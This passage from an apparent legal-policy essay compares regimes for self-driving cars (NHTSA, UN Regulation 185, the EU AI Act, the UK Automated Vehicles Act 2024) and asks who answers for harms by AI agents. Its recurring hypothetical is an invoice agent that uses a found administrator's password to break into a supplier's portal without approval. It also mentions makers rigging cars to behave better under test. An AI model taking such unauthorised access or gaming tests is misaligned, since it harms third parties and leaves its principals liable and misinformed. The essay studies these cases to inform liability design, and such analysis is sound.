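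Some vehicle standards are so specific that they assume a driver with hands and feet, which has been an obstacle for driverless cars. Standard No. 135 requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A requirement of this kind stopped Google in 2016. In 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement for vehicles that only software will ever drive, its fifth such rulemaking under its automated vehicle framework, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. The comment period ran to July 27, 2026. The pedal requirement stands until a final rule takes effect, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

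The agency has worked through other standards in the same way. In March it proposed two changes for vehicles without manual controls (Truck Driver News, *NHTSA Proposes Rule Changes for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). On October 23 it announced a proposal to amend the lighting standard to allow blue-green lights that mark a vehicle as driverless and to eliminate manual controls that such a vehicle doesn't need (Carter, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, 2026). The head of NHTSA has told reporters that the agency will "absolutely" consider ending the requirement for steering wheels in driverless cars (Claims Journal, *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels*, 2026).

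All of these changes remove or adapt rules that assumed a driver, and none requires an automated system to drive well. As of late June 2026, NHTSA had not proposed any performance standard for automated driving systems, according to Sidley. NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, its plan for a voluntary national program to oversee automated vehicles.

The gap may not last. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. The competency standards in the September strategy are part of the same effort. NHTSA plans to ask for public comment, and then expects to choose a set of driving skills and write an objective, practicable and repeatable test for each.

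The main bill in Congress is Representative Bob Latta's SELF DRIVE Act, which narrowly cleared a House panel in February. It would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. This approach follows naturally from treating the driving system as equipment, but it is also the shift to federal control that Widen and Koopman warn against.

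### Approval before sale

EU lawmakers concluded that type-approval tests would not be enough for fully automated vehicles, because the systems are so complex. Their regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also requires the maker to provide documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant traffic scenarios throughout its lifetime, and to run a safety management system.

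The new UN regulation extends much the same method to other countries. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that governments meeting in Geneva on June 24, 2026 held two votes on identical sets of rules. One vote came under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. More than half took part and agreed unanimously, and a vehicle that one of these countries approves can go on sale in the others without further checks. The other vote came under a 1998 agreement, where the United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries in favor. That agreement has no provision for countries to recognize each other's approvals, and each country decides separately what to do with the text. Sidley's lawyers think the United States almost certainly will not copy the text into American law.

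The regulation, provisionally No. 185, is not yet in force. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30 started a six-month period for objections. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, around January 30, 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object, which would be surprising after a unanimous vote.

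Sidley's summary of the January 2026 draft describes the regulation's four main parts. A maker needs a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development through the years after sale, with internal and independent audits. It needs a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. It must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and must convince the authority that its simulators are credible. After release it must monitor the fleet, investigate and report safety-related events, and use what it learns. The vehicle must also carry a safety data recorder.

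Suppose the taxi's maker claims that its cars stop at red lights everywhere in their service area. In its argument, the maker might explain how the cameras pick out a signal against a low sun, and as evidence it might present results from several thousand simulated junctions and a few hundred real ones. An official could choose a junction and ask for a demonstration there. If a taxi then ran a red light, the maker would have to work out which part of the argument was wrong.

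### Europe's product law for AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies product-safety law to AI. It resembles the EU's rules for machinery and toys, under which a maker assesses its product against legal requirements, documents the result, attaches the CE mark and monitors the product for problems after sale. Vehicles remain mostly under their own type-approval rules. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that the act's vocabulary can mislead. The "provider" is the developer, and the "deployer" is the firm that uses the system, which most people would call the user.

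The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These are AI systems that serve as safety components in regulated products, and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the listed uses the provider assesses its own compliance, which is closer to American self-certification than to European type approval. Firms that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models on which most agents run. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test for and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

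As passed, the act banned certain practices from February 2025 and applied its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

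The invoice agent would mostly fall outside the high-risk rules because collecting invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The company selling the bookkeeping service would owe little beyond general duties, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine. If the same agent screened job applicants, the full set of duties could apply. The act sorts systems largely by their intended purpose, and a general agent's purpose is whatever the user asks for. But a list of uses is a poor guide to the risk, because an agent that steals a password is dangerous whether the password protects invoices or job applications.

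Robots can fall under both the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules, an overlap that Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Embodied AI* as confusing and tangled. They also doubt that existing robot rules suit machines that act with high autonomy and keep learning, because safety testing relies on the machine staying the same afterward.

### Whether an AI system is a product

Someone who sues over a defective product must first show that it is legally a product. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, software is a product. American courts decide the question case by case, and they have often seen software as a service or a form of speech.

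Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle by statute whether AI systems are products. The bill would classify them as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of warranty. A company that deploys someone else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it.

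The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the company's chatbot app, died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the chats. She also declined, at that early stage, to accept the company's argument that its chatbot's words were protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

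Other courts have disagreed over whether software is a product, which makes *Garcia* hard to generalize. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for estimating whether a defendant could safely be released before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. Within about a month in 2023, a state judge in Los Angeles rejected product liability as a poor fit for social media platforms, while a federal judge in Oakland examined the apps feature by feature and let some of the claims proceed.

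Conway's distinction would probably help the supplier whose portal the invoice agent entered. Logging in with a stolen password doesn't express an idea, so the complaint would be about how the agent works, not what it said. The supplier would still have to answer the objection that a bookkeeping agent, which a firm sets up for each client, is a service rather than a product. That objection would be weaker for a mass-market app.

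### Conduct rules return through the design standard

Calling something a product doesn't settle what its standard should require. Driving has no single thing to measure, as braking does. The UN drafters dealt with this partly by writing rules that could appear in a traffic code. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the January draft provides that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and requires the system to comply with traffic law. These are conduct rules that the manufacturer answers for. They are sensible, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular swerve broke one, and Widen and Koopman wanted a jury to make that judgment.

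The drafters also asked makers to explain their reasoning. Session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. Proposed guidance would let each maker explain how it compares its system with a competent and careful human driver, and would not presume that any one method is better than another. A company with a mediocre car might therefore do well under these rules if it writes excellent safety cases.

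Reports from the road are the best protection against that. If a safety case predicts that a fleet will almost never run a red light, and the fleet runs forty in a month, the authority has evidence against the prediction. Much then depends on whether the authority has staff who read the reports and are willing to act on them. The FIA, the world motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of a framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology", which seems about right.

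American officials have used product regulation to address how vehicles behave on the road without waiting for a new standard. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation pressed developers to fix self-driving vehicles that got in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. A human driver who blocks an ambulance gets a ticket under state law, but when a fleet does it, the federal government asks for an engineering change, which may well do more good.

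Regulators could write useful design rules for AI agents too. An agent might have to ask before it uses a login that its user didn't supply, or get approval for payments over a certain sum. A tester could check both, and the rule about logins would have stopped the invoice agent. Neither rule would stop an agent from filling in a false customs declaration or settling prices with a competitor's agent. To cover those cases, a regulator has to keep adding rules or require developers to build agents that obey the law. The second option is O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, but with the duty on the developer alone. Reed and colleagues contrast agents with self-driving vehicles, which suit testing and certification before use because the rules can be specific to driving, whereas an agent is a general-purpose technology that people adapt to individual jobs.

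### Changes after approval

Periodic certification cannot track how software updates change an automated vehicle's behavior, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026), which compares American approaches. A car could pass its tests in March and drive differently after an update in April, while its certificate would still describe the version that was tested.

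Regulators can handle software changes in cars reasonably well by examining the maker's procedures for changing the software, as well as the version on the day of the test. The UN rules do this through the safety management system. The AI Act treats changes to high-risk systems similarly. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment does not. Both methods assume that the maker knows about every change.

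Agents often change without anyone issuing an update. Reed and colleagues adopt the term "runtime behavioural drift" for shifts in an agent's behavior as its interactions accumulate. An agent can also recruit other agents, some of them untrustworthy, and choose new tools. After a few months, the invoice agent might be working from notes on two hundred earlier jobs, with help from a smaller agent that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. Each component could match its documentation without any examiner having looked at the combination. A developer could limit this by restricting the agent to a fixed set of tools and wiping its memory between jobs, but the agent would be much less useful.

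### When nothing malfunctions

The invoice agent arguably worked as its developer intended. When one route failed, it found another, which is why people pay for agents. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. The bookkeeper chose the goal, and the crime was in how the agent pursued it.

Self-driving cars can also break the law by design. A maker might program its taxis to keep pace with traffic moving slightly above the speed limit because it considers slower cars a hazard. The taxis would then be speeding without any malfunction. But the speed limit is public and the taxis can check it, so an engineer could quickly write a test for speeding, and a regulator could order the maker to remove the behavior.

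Whether an agent acts lawfully can depend on facts outside the product. If the supplier had given the bookkeeper's firm permission to use the administrator's account, the same login would have been lawful, and inspecting the software would not reveal whether the firm had that permission. The developer could build an agent that asks, and probably should, but an agent that asks about every doubtful permission leaves its user doing much of the work. This dependence on outside facts is the hardest problem for the product view, and better testing doesn't solve it, because the test would have to include the customer's contracts.

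It is also unclear who the maker is. A carmaker buys parts from hundreds of suppliers and then certifies the whole car. Reed and colleagues, whose project receives funding from Microsoft, find that nobody plays that role for AI agents. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them. Deployers adapt the models to the settings where harm happens, and they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers. Users understand the job but may know nothing about the models' flaws. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so putting the whole burden on one company makes it responsible for things it could neither know about nor control.

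In the car analogy, the bookkeeping service assembled and sold the finished product, and the developer supplied the engine. The analogy is awkward because the model, unlike an engine, chose to use the password. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm that uses the AI primarily responsible and add duties for developers and deployers according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. That is fair, but it gives up the simplicity of having one maker to sue. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer would take on a developer's liability by substantially changing the system or intentionally misusing it. Adapting the model is the deployer's whole business, so there would be much dispute over which changes are substantial.

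## View three: a licensed company takes over the driver's duties

Reed and colleagues found that nobody in the AI supply chain puts the parts together and certifies the whole, as a carmaker does. Britain faced a version of that problem with self-driving cars. Under its new scheme, no car may legally drive itself until a company has taken responsibility for its driving and the government has accepted that company. The conduct rules stay the same, so the car must still stop at a red light. If it doesn't, a regulator takes the matter up with the company.

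### A reform still waiting for its regulations

The plan came from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that review the law and recommend reforms. The commissions made 75 recommendations after three consultations and more than 350 meetings. Because an automated driving system falls under both vehicle rules and driver rules, they wanted one scheme to cover how a maker builds the system and how it drives.

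The plan became law as the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which received royal assent on May 20, 2024. The Act is mostly a framework that ministers have to fill in with regulations. They cannot authorize any vehicle until a statement of safety principles has taken effect. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. It also promised small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026, under separate permits for passenger services. On that timetable, the central parts of the Act are still untried in late 2026, so the journey below shows how they are meant to work.

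### One commute under the Act

A commuter's car might have two self-driving features. One drives on a ring road while the commuter sits in the driving seat, and the other takes the empty car from the office door to a car park a mile away.

The commuter cannot legally treat either feature as self-driving until the UK transport secretary decides that the car passes the self-driving test in section 1. The maker must intend the feature to let the car travel under the control of its equipment, with nobody watching the car or the road in order to step in. The car must also be able to do this "safely and legally", which means to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A pass covers only particular places and conditions, so the car might pass for the ring road in daylight but not for a village lane in snow.

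This test is additional to type approval. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), type approval establishes that a vehicle meets technical requirements, so that its owner can register it, while authorization determines whether legal responsibilities change. A car with only type approval can be sold, but the person at the wheel is still its driver. The test does not use the SAE levels, because they describe what the designer intended and the Law Commissions wanted a regulator to check what the car can do.

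Every authorization needs an authorised self-driving entity, the company that answers for how the car drives. It may be the carmaker, a software developer or a partnership of the two. Under section 6, it has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. Ministers must write rules to ensure that it is reputable, financially sound and competent. The Law Commissions also wanted it to show that it had been closely involved in assessing the car's safety and could afford a recall. A public register names the company behind each authorization, so a cyclist with a complaint can find out where to send it.

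On the ring road, the commuter switches on the first feature and becomes the user-in-charge, the Act's term for a person in the car who could take control but is not controlling it. If the car then runs a red light, the commuter has committed no offense. The same immunity covers speeding and dangerous driving, according to the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*.

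The immunity covers only the driving. A user-in-charge must hold a license, be fit to drive, stay awake in the driving seat and not use a phone. The user still has to insure the car, secure any load, see that children wear seat belts and pay the tolls. Anyone who gets out and leaves the car in a prohibited place is liable for the parking offense, even if the car picked the spot.

Then heavy rain begins, and the car issues a transition demand, which signals that the commuter must take control by the end of a set period. Under section 7, ministers must make rules so that, as far as practicable, anyone who might legally be in that seat can perceive the signal, including people with disabilities. The period must be long enough for the person to get ready and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends, give a second alert at that point, and cope safely if nobody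 responds. A commuter who ignores the demand loses the immunity when the period ends, unless the offense results from the car's failure to cope as the rules require.

Britain addresses Koopman's moral crumple zone by giving some protection to a commuter who does take over. If an offense results from something the car did before the handover, the commuter is liable only if careless driving after the handover contributed to it.

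French law protects the driver only if the driver engaged the system in line with its terms of use, and Tennessee has a similar condition. The Law Commissions rejected this approach because makers could keep adding conditions to shift responsibility onto the user. A clause might forbid use in heavy rain, for example, and leave the user to judge whether the rain was heavy. They preferred a system that cannot be switched on outside the conditions it can handle. They made an exception for sabotage, such as blowing a hairdryer on a temperature sensor so that the car doesn't detect that it is freezing. The Act follows them on both points.

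At the office the commuter gets out and the second feature drives the empty car away. There is now no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator, which ministers can provide for under section 12, has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Its staff don't watch the road, because a car that needs someone to watch it does not count as self-driving. They respond when the car reports that it is stuck or has hit something. The Department for Transport compares the operator's role in some respects to that of a bus company. The operator and the authorised self-driving entity may be the same firm. Anyone who knowingly sends a car out with neither a driver nor a licensed operator faces up to two years in prison, or up to life if the car kills somebody. The robotaxi that hit the cyclist would make all its journeys in this mode.

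### What it means for a car to commit an infraction

Under section 8 of the British statute, a minister may suspend or withdraw a car's authorization if the vehicle "has committed a traffic infraction", and the penalties in sections 34 to 36 depend on similar words. Section 44 defines a traffic infraction as anything a vehicle does while driving itself that would be an offense, or would bring a penalty charge, had a person been in control. Running the red light on the ring road therefore counts as an infraction, although the car has no duties of its own and nobody can punish it. This is O'Keefe's fictive approach in an actual statute, and the consequences fall on the company.

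The imaginary driver has no state of mind, so officials must assume that they can prove nothing about what it was thinking. This doesn't matter for running a red light, where a driver's thoughts are irrelevant, but it appears to exclude offenses that depend on intention or knowledge.

If the minister is satisfied that the car committed an infraction, they can send the company any of three notices. A compliance notice requires it to take steps that make similar infractions less likely. A redress notice requires it to put right or compensate for trouble the infraction caused other road users, even if only "inconvenience or annoyance". The Law Commissions gave the example of a fleet that kept straying into bus lanes and had to compensate bus passengers for their longer journeys. The injured cyclist doesn't depend on a redress notice, because an insurer pays first under an earlier law. A monetary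 penalty notice is a fine. Ministers must set the maximum by regulation and may tie it to the company's turnover. The company escapes all three if the infraction was wholly the fault of the licensed operator.

The strongest sanction is withdrawal of the authorization, which is possible after a single infraction. A minister who suspects an infraction can suspend the authorization while investigating.

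The regulator first has to learn about the infraction. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission worked through a case in which a speed camera catches a car doing 37 miles an hour in a 30 zone. The police write to the car's registered keeper, as they do now. The keeper replies that the car was driving itself and provides the data, and the police pass the matter to the regulator. *Automated Vehicles* (2019), the commissions' analysis of replies to their first consultation, records some good objections to this process. The Crown Prosecution Service pointed out that the company behind the system would probably own the data and might refuse to release it as proprietary. FiveAI, a self-driving start-up, noted that if the car's clock and the camera's clock differed by a few seconds, it might be impossible to tell who had been driving.

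The UK Parliament dealt with most of the first problem, though engineers still need to improve the clocks. The minister can demand information directly from the company, which commits an offense if it fails to provide it. If a car has more than one feature, its authorization must also make it possible to tell which one, if any, is on at a given moment.

### Why the company is not simply the driver

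The Law Commissions rejected the simpler option of treating the company as the driver and ticketing it. Mostly for practical reasons, they didn't want the company to face blame or prosecution "simply because a human driver would be blamed in similar circumstances."

A human driver can settle a £130 fine by paying it, but a regulator would learn nothing from the same fine about why a fleet misread a speed limit. The Law Commissions expected most infractions to come from missed signs and from maps not updated after a limit changed. They wanted the regulator to ask the company how an infraction happened, hear its side and then choose a response, such as an informal warning or an order to fix the maps. They also saw small infractions as early evidence of bigger faults, and wanted the regulator to look into every one referred to it, dangerous or not.

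Criminal courts are poorly suited to enforcing the company's duties. The Law Commissions described criminal sanctions as expensive, slow and uncertain in outcome, and thought regulatory sanctions could be faster and more proportionate. Above all, they wanted companies to learn from mistakes and discuss them openly, as happens in aviation. A company that expects to be prosecuted tends to consult its lawyers before discussing a mistake.

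Industry also argued that driving offenses were written for people. Mills & Reeve's *Automated Vehicles* (2021), the law firm's reply to the third consultation, argues that human drivers get tired, drunk and distracted, and have their own attitudes to risk and to the chance of being caught, so their offenses are a poor starting point for a company's liability. FiveAI had earlier said that regulators should judge a system by the standard a safe system ought to reach, and that equating it with a human was a mistake. The Law Commissions accepted about half of this. Human offenses still determine whether an infraction has happened, but human penalties don't follow. I think this is the right division, because people crossing the road have to be able to rely on the same rules whatever is driving.

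In the first consultation, 91 of the 102 respondents who answered the question about sanctions agreed with a range of regulatory ones, and 4 disagreed. But the objectors raised serious concerns. Living Streets Hackney, a pedestrian group, wanted criminal offenses. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, doubted that a penalty would trouble a large multinational. Cycling UK predicted that a regulator would hesitate to withdraw approval from a big operator once people depended on it to get around. Linking fines to turnover would help with the RAC Foundation's concern. Nothing in the Act removes Cycling UK's, though the regulator can at least issue compliance notices before it takes a whole fleet off the road.

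### Prosecuting the cover-up

The Law Commissions did want prosecutions for companies that mislead the regulator, because it relies on them to explain their mistakes truthfully. They had in mind a company that suppresses poor test results, or installs software that makes a car behave better in tests than on the road. Existing crimes such as fraud and corporate manslaughter left gaps. The treatment of companies also contrasted awkwardly with that of human drivers, who often go to prison when they kill or seriously injure someone.

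Under section 24, a company commits an offense if it gives the minister false or misleading safety information, or withholds safety information it has a duty to provide. Individuals can go to prison for up to five years. Section 25 raises the maximum to 14 years if the true information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

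If the taxi maker's tests of its cameras against a low sun showed the cars missing red lights at sunset, and it left those results out of its application, it would have committed the section 24 offense before any car hit anyone. If a taxi then ran a red light at sunset and seriously injured the cyclist, section 25 would apply. If the maker had honestly failed to find the fault, it could face notices and fines instead.

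The company has a defense if it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions. Ministers can require it to nominate a person to be responsible for the information, and that person is guilty too unless they can prove the same. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to or connived at the offense. That arrangement came out of the consultation, where developers explained that the people who know most about safety in such companies are often technical leads with no seat on the board, while a finance director might know nothing about it.

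The Law Commissions did not recommend a general duty for companies to volunteer safety concerns. They thought it would be hard to say when a suspicion becomes something a company must disclose, and preferred that the regulator regularly ask open questions, such as whether the company knew of any other safety concerns. This approach would depend heavily on the regulator remembering to ask. The UK Parliament allowed for a stricter approach by letting ministers include a duty to share information in the authorization rules.

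### Germany, Australia and France

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The law is in force and requires a human technical supervisor, who monitors the vehicle remotely, can switch off the self-driving function and can approve a maneuver when the vehicle cannot proceed on its own. The vehicle's keeper must ensure that someone does this job and that the vehicle is in good order, and the manufacturer has separate duties. The Law Commissions note that a later ordinance also requires the keeper to check the vehicle thoroughly every 90 days and send the results to the federal motor transport authority. German law therefore divides duties among three parties, while Britain gives most of them to one or two licensed companies.

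Australia has planned a scheme much closer to Britain's. Its governments consulted in 2024 on a national Automated Vehicle Safety Law, then due to start in 2026. A company, called the automated driving system entity, would certify that its system is safe and remain responsible for how it drives. The Law Commissions used the same name until people objected that the safety of the system cannot be separated from the safety of the whole vehicle.

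France took roughly the approach that Britain avoided. Under orders issued in April 2021 and applied since September 2022, the person at the wheel is still called the driver but is not criminally responsible for the system's maneuvers if they followed the terms of use. The manufacturer or its agent is liable for any resulting breach and pays the fine. The driver must still respond to some events, such as an approaching ambulance. This is simpler than the British scheme and probably cheaper to run, but a manufacturer that pays each fine promptly has less reason to explain what went wrong.

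### Five levels of AI agent

The European think tank Interface has tried to apply the British approach to AI agents. Its *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) sorts agents into five levels, based on how wide a range of tasks the agent handles, who decides when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach. Under this scheme, liability moves to the developer as the user's control shrinks. The levels are separate from the SAE's but serve a similar purpose.

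| Level | What the agent is like | Who mainly answers for harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Narrow, predefined tasks with plenty of oversight | The user |
| 3 | More capable, but the user still has real control | Mostly the user, though Interface also describes the shift as starting here |
| 4 | Broad goals, perhaps with checks such as sign-off for payments | Increasingly the developer |
| 5 | Open-ended goals and access, with little human involvement | Mainly the developer, perhaps under strict liability |

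Interface uses "developer" to mean everyone on the supply side, from the firm that trained the model to the firm that connected it to tools. It would often hold them jointly responsible, so that an injured person needn't work out which of them made the mistake. It also hopes the heavier liability at Level 5 would lead developers to build in approval steps that keep their agents at Level 3 or 4.

The invoice agent belongs near the top of this scale because it browsed the open web, chose its own method, and logged in without anyone's approval. The developer would therefore be mainly responsible for the break-in. If the bookkeeper had turned on a setting that required approval for each new login, the same software would rank lower, and a bookkeeper who approved the use of the stolen password would have little ground for complaint.

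Interface's account of British law is imprecise on two important points. It describes users as liable when they are "in charge" of the vehicle, but the user-in-charge is the person with the immunity. It also describes both British statutes as classifying vehicles by levels of autonomy. The Law Commissions deliberately avoided levels, and Parliament enacted a test that a feature either passes or fails in given conditions. Responsibility therefore moves at identifiable moments, such as when the feature turns on or a transition period ends. If AI agents were classified by five levels and no regulator assigned them, a court would have to decide after the harm which level the agent had been at. Interface concedes that measuring an agent's autonomy is an open research problem.

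I would keep Interface's principle that liability should follow control and use the British handover to apply it. Interface asks what the agent's equivalent of a transition demand might be. The obvious candidate is a question to the user. When the portal rejects its login, the agent could report that it has found an administrator's password and ask permission to use it. From then on the choice is the bookkeeper's. This is easier for an agent than for a car on a ring road, because the agent can stop and wait indefinitely.

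But developers could abuse requests for permission. If an agent asks forty times a day, its user will soon click yes without reading, and the developer will have forty records showing that the user agreed. These requests would resemble the long lists of conditions that the Law Commissions distrusted. A rule modeled on section 7 would have to cover whether the agent asked, how clear the request was, and how much the user could be expected to understand.

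Copying the British definition of an infraction for AI agents would create another problem. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, so if officials had to assume that they could prove nothing about the imaginary person's state of mind, the invoice agent's break-in would not count as an infraction. Drafters could avoid this by listing acts that are forbidden regardless of intent, or by using the reasonable-person test that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest.

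Interface also warns against applying its principle too simply. If less control always meant less liability, users would have a reason to pick the most autonomous agent and stop paying attention. The British user-in-charge can relax because a regulator has examined the car, but none has examined the invoice agent. Interface therefore wants the bookkeeper's firm to remain responsible for choosing an agent sensibly.

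### A register of agents

The scheme could begin with a register before anyone tries to license agents. Interface suggests registries or approval processes for highly autonomous agents, and asks whether Level 5 agents should need authorization for some high-risk or open-ended uses. Its suggestion builds on *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), in which Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving agents identifiers and logging what they do. People often can't tell that an agent is acting or whose it is. Arbel and colleagues want a similar "thin identity" that ties each action to a human or a firm.

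The bookkeeping service might register its agent and name the company responsible for it. When the agent visited the supplier's portal, it would present an identifier, which the portal would check against the register before letting the agent in. If the agent later did damage, the supplier could look up the company and write to it. Britain's register of authorised vehicles gives the cyclist much the same way to find the responsible company.

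The invoice agent, however, got in by logging on as the administrator. A program using someone else's password has no reason to show its own identifier, and its login would look like a human employee's. The register would help only if the developer had built the agent to always identify itself, or if the company kept logs that an investigator could match to the break-in. Using an unregistered agent would also have to be illegal, under something like Britain's offense of sending out a car without a driver or a licensed operator. Police would find it much harder to spot an unregistered copy of an agent on a rented server than an empty driving seat. Registration would probably work best where agents already have to pass a check, such as when opening a bank account or making a payment.

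### One name for many suppliers

Carmakers raised early on the main difficulty with making a single company responsible. In its reply to the first consultation, BMW said that many suppliers provide components for an automated driving system, and that the law should recognize them, because sanctions improve systems most when they reach the firm that can make the improvement. The engineering firm Jacobs wanted the manufacturer or designer to bear some responsibility as well. A third group pointed out that a foreign company might have developed the whole system.

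The Law Commissions reasonably replied that the industry could decide which company would be responsible. It could be a carmaker, a software firm or a joint venture, as long as it had really taken part in assessing the vehicle's safety. It would be the regulator's first point of contact, and it could presumably write contracts that pass the cost of a bad sensor on to the sensor's maker. The regulator only has to withhold permission until one company agrees to answer for the result. It doesn't need to find a company that controls everything, and there may not be one. A company about to accept that responsibility also has good reason to question its suppliers first.

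This works less well for AI agents. The bookkeeping service could sign for the invoice agent, but it didn't train the model and may not be able to find out how the model behaves when a login fails. Interface notes that the firms at the end of the chain often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because the large developers dictate the contracts. A licensing authority could require the developer to sign jointly or hand over its test results, which is more than the bookkeeping service could obtain alone. For a model whose weights anyone can download, there may be no developer willing to sign. Anyone who wanted to run it would then have to take on the role or do without the model.

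These requirements fall hardest on small firms. A company needs money, a clean record, people who can write a safety case and someone willing to risk prison over its contents. Interface mentions the argument that stricter liability deters smaller firms and delays useful products, but reports that the evidence is inconclusive. In the British consultation, Wayve, then a young London company, agreed that all the proposed sanctions could have a place. FiveAI objected to letting the regulator dictate technical fixes, and the Law Commissions changed their plan so that the regulator would specify the result and the company would choose the method. Oxbotica, another start-up, opposed the criminal offenses. These were well-funded firms hoping to put cars on public roads, though, and they expected heavy regulation from the start.

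The Act gives ministers some room to limit the burden, since they can authorize a single named vehicle instead of a whole type and base fees on the cost of regulating. But software firms can be smaller than car firms. Two people can build a useful agent in a month, and if every agent needed a license, they would probably sell their idea to a large developer instead. I would require licenses only for agents that can do serious damage quickly, such as those that move large sums or control physical equipment, and ask the rest only to register. Under that rule, the invoice agent would not have needed a license. The supplier would have had a company to contact, but no regulator would have examined the agent before it found the password.

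## View four: the person or firm using the agent keeps the duties

Even if no regulator has examined an agent, someone set it to work. The supplier could trace the invoice agent to the bookkeeper's firm fairly quickly, since the agent was collecting that firm's invoices. People who hold the fourth view would look no further than the firm. They argue that it had duties before it bought the software and kept all of them when it handed the job to a machine.

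### Acting through something else

Courts have long held people responsible for what they do through a tool or an employee. Someone who throws a brick through a window has broken the window, and a merchant whose clerk signs a contract on the merchant's behalf has to honor it. If an AI agent is like the brick, its acts are its user's acts. If it is like the clerk, its user is responsible for them as an employer would be. Courts don't have to choose between the comparisons, because the user is responsible either way. Legislators don't have to define a computer as a driver, write a safety standard or open a licensing office. This view therefore needs less new law than the other three, and it covers agents already in use.

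Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to give. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal sided with the customer and treated the airline as equally responsible for its chatbot's statements and the rest of its website.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, generalizes from the case, arguing that an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it and that the law should treat it that way. His main reason is that if businesses could blame faulty software, they would have an incentive to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with it, because it would be cheaper and would also absolve them of its mistakes. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about the same substitution and wanted to give the software duties of its own,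 but Schneier thinks it is enough for the business to keep the duties it already had.

A German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court rejected both defenses and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities." A search engine that lists other people's pages can say that someone else wrote the words, but no other publisher wrote the summaries. Schneier estimates that they contain errors about 16,000 times a second, though his arithmetic seems to assume a summary on every search. If the ruling stands, it could be devastating for the feature.

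These were easy cases for the fourth view, because each company ran the system and used it to speak to the public in its own name. Google had also built its system, so a judge who put all the duties on makers would have reached the same result. The bookkeeper's firm built nothing, and it intended only an ordinary login to the supplier's portal.

### Ferguson's tool

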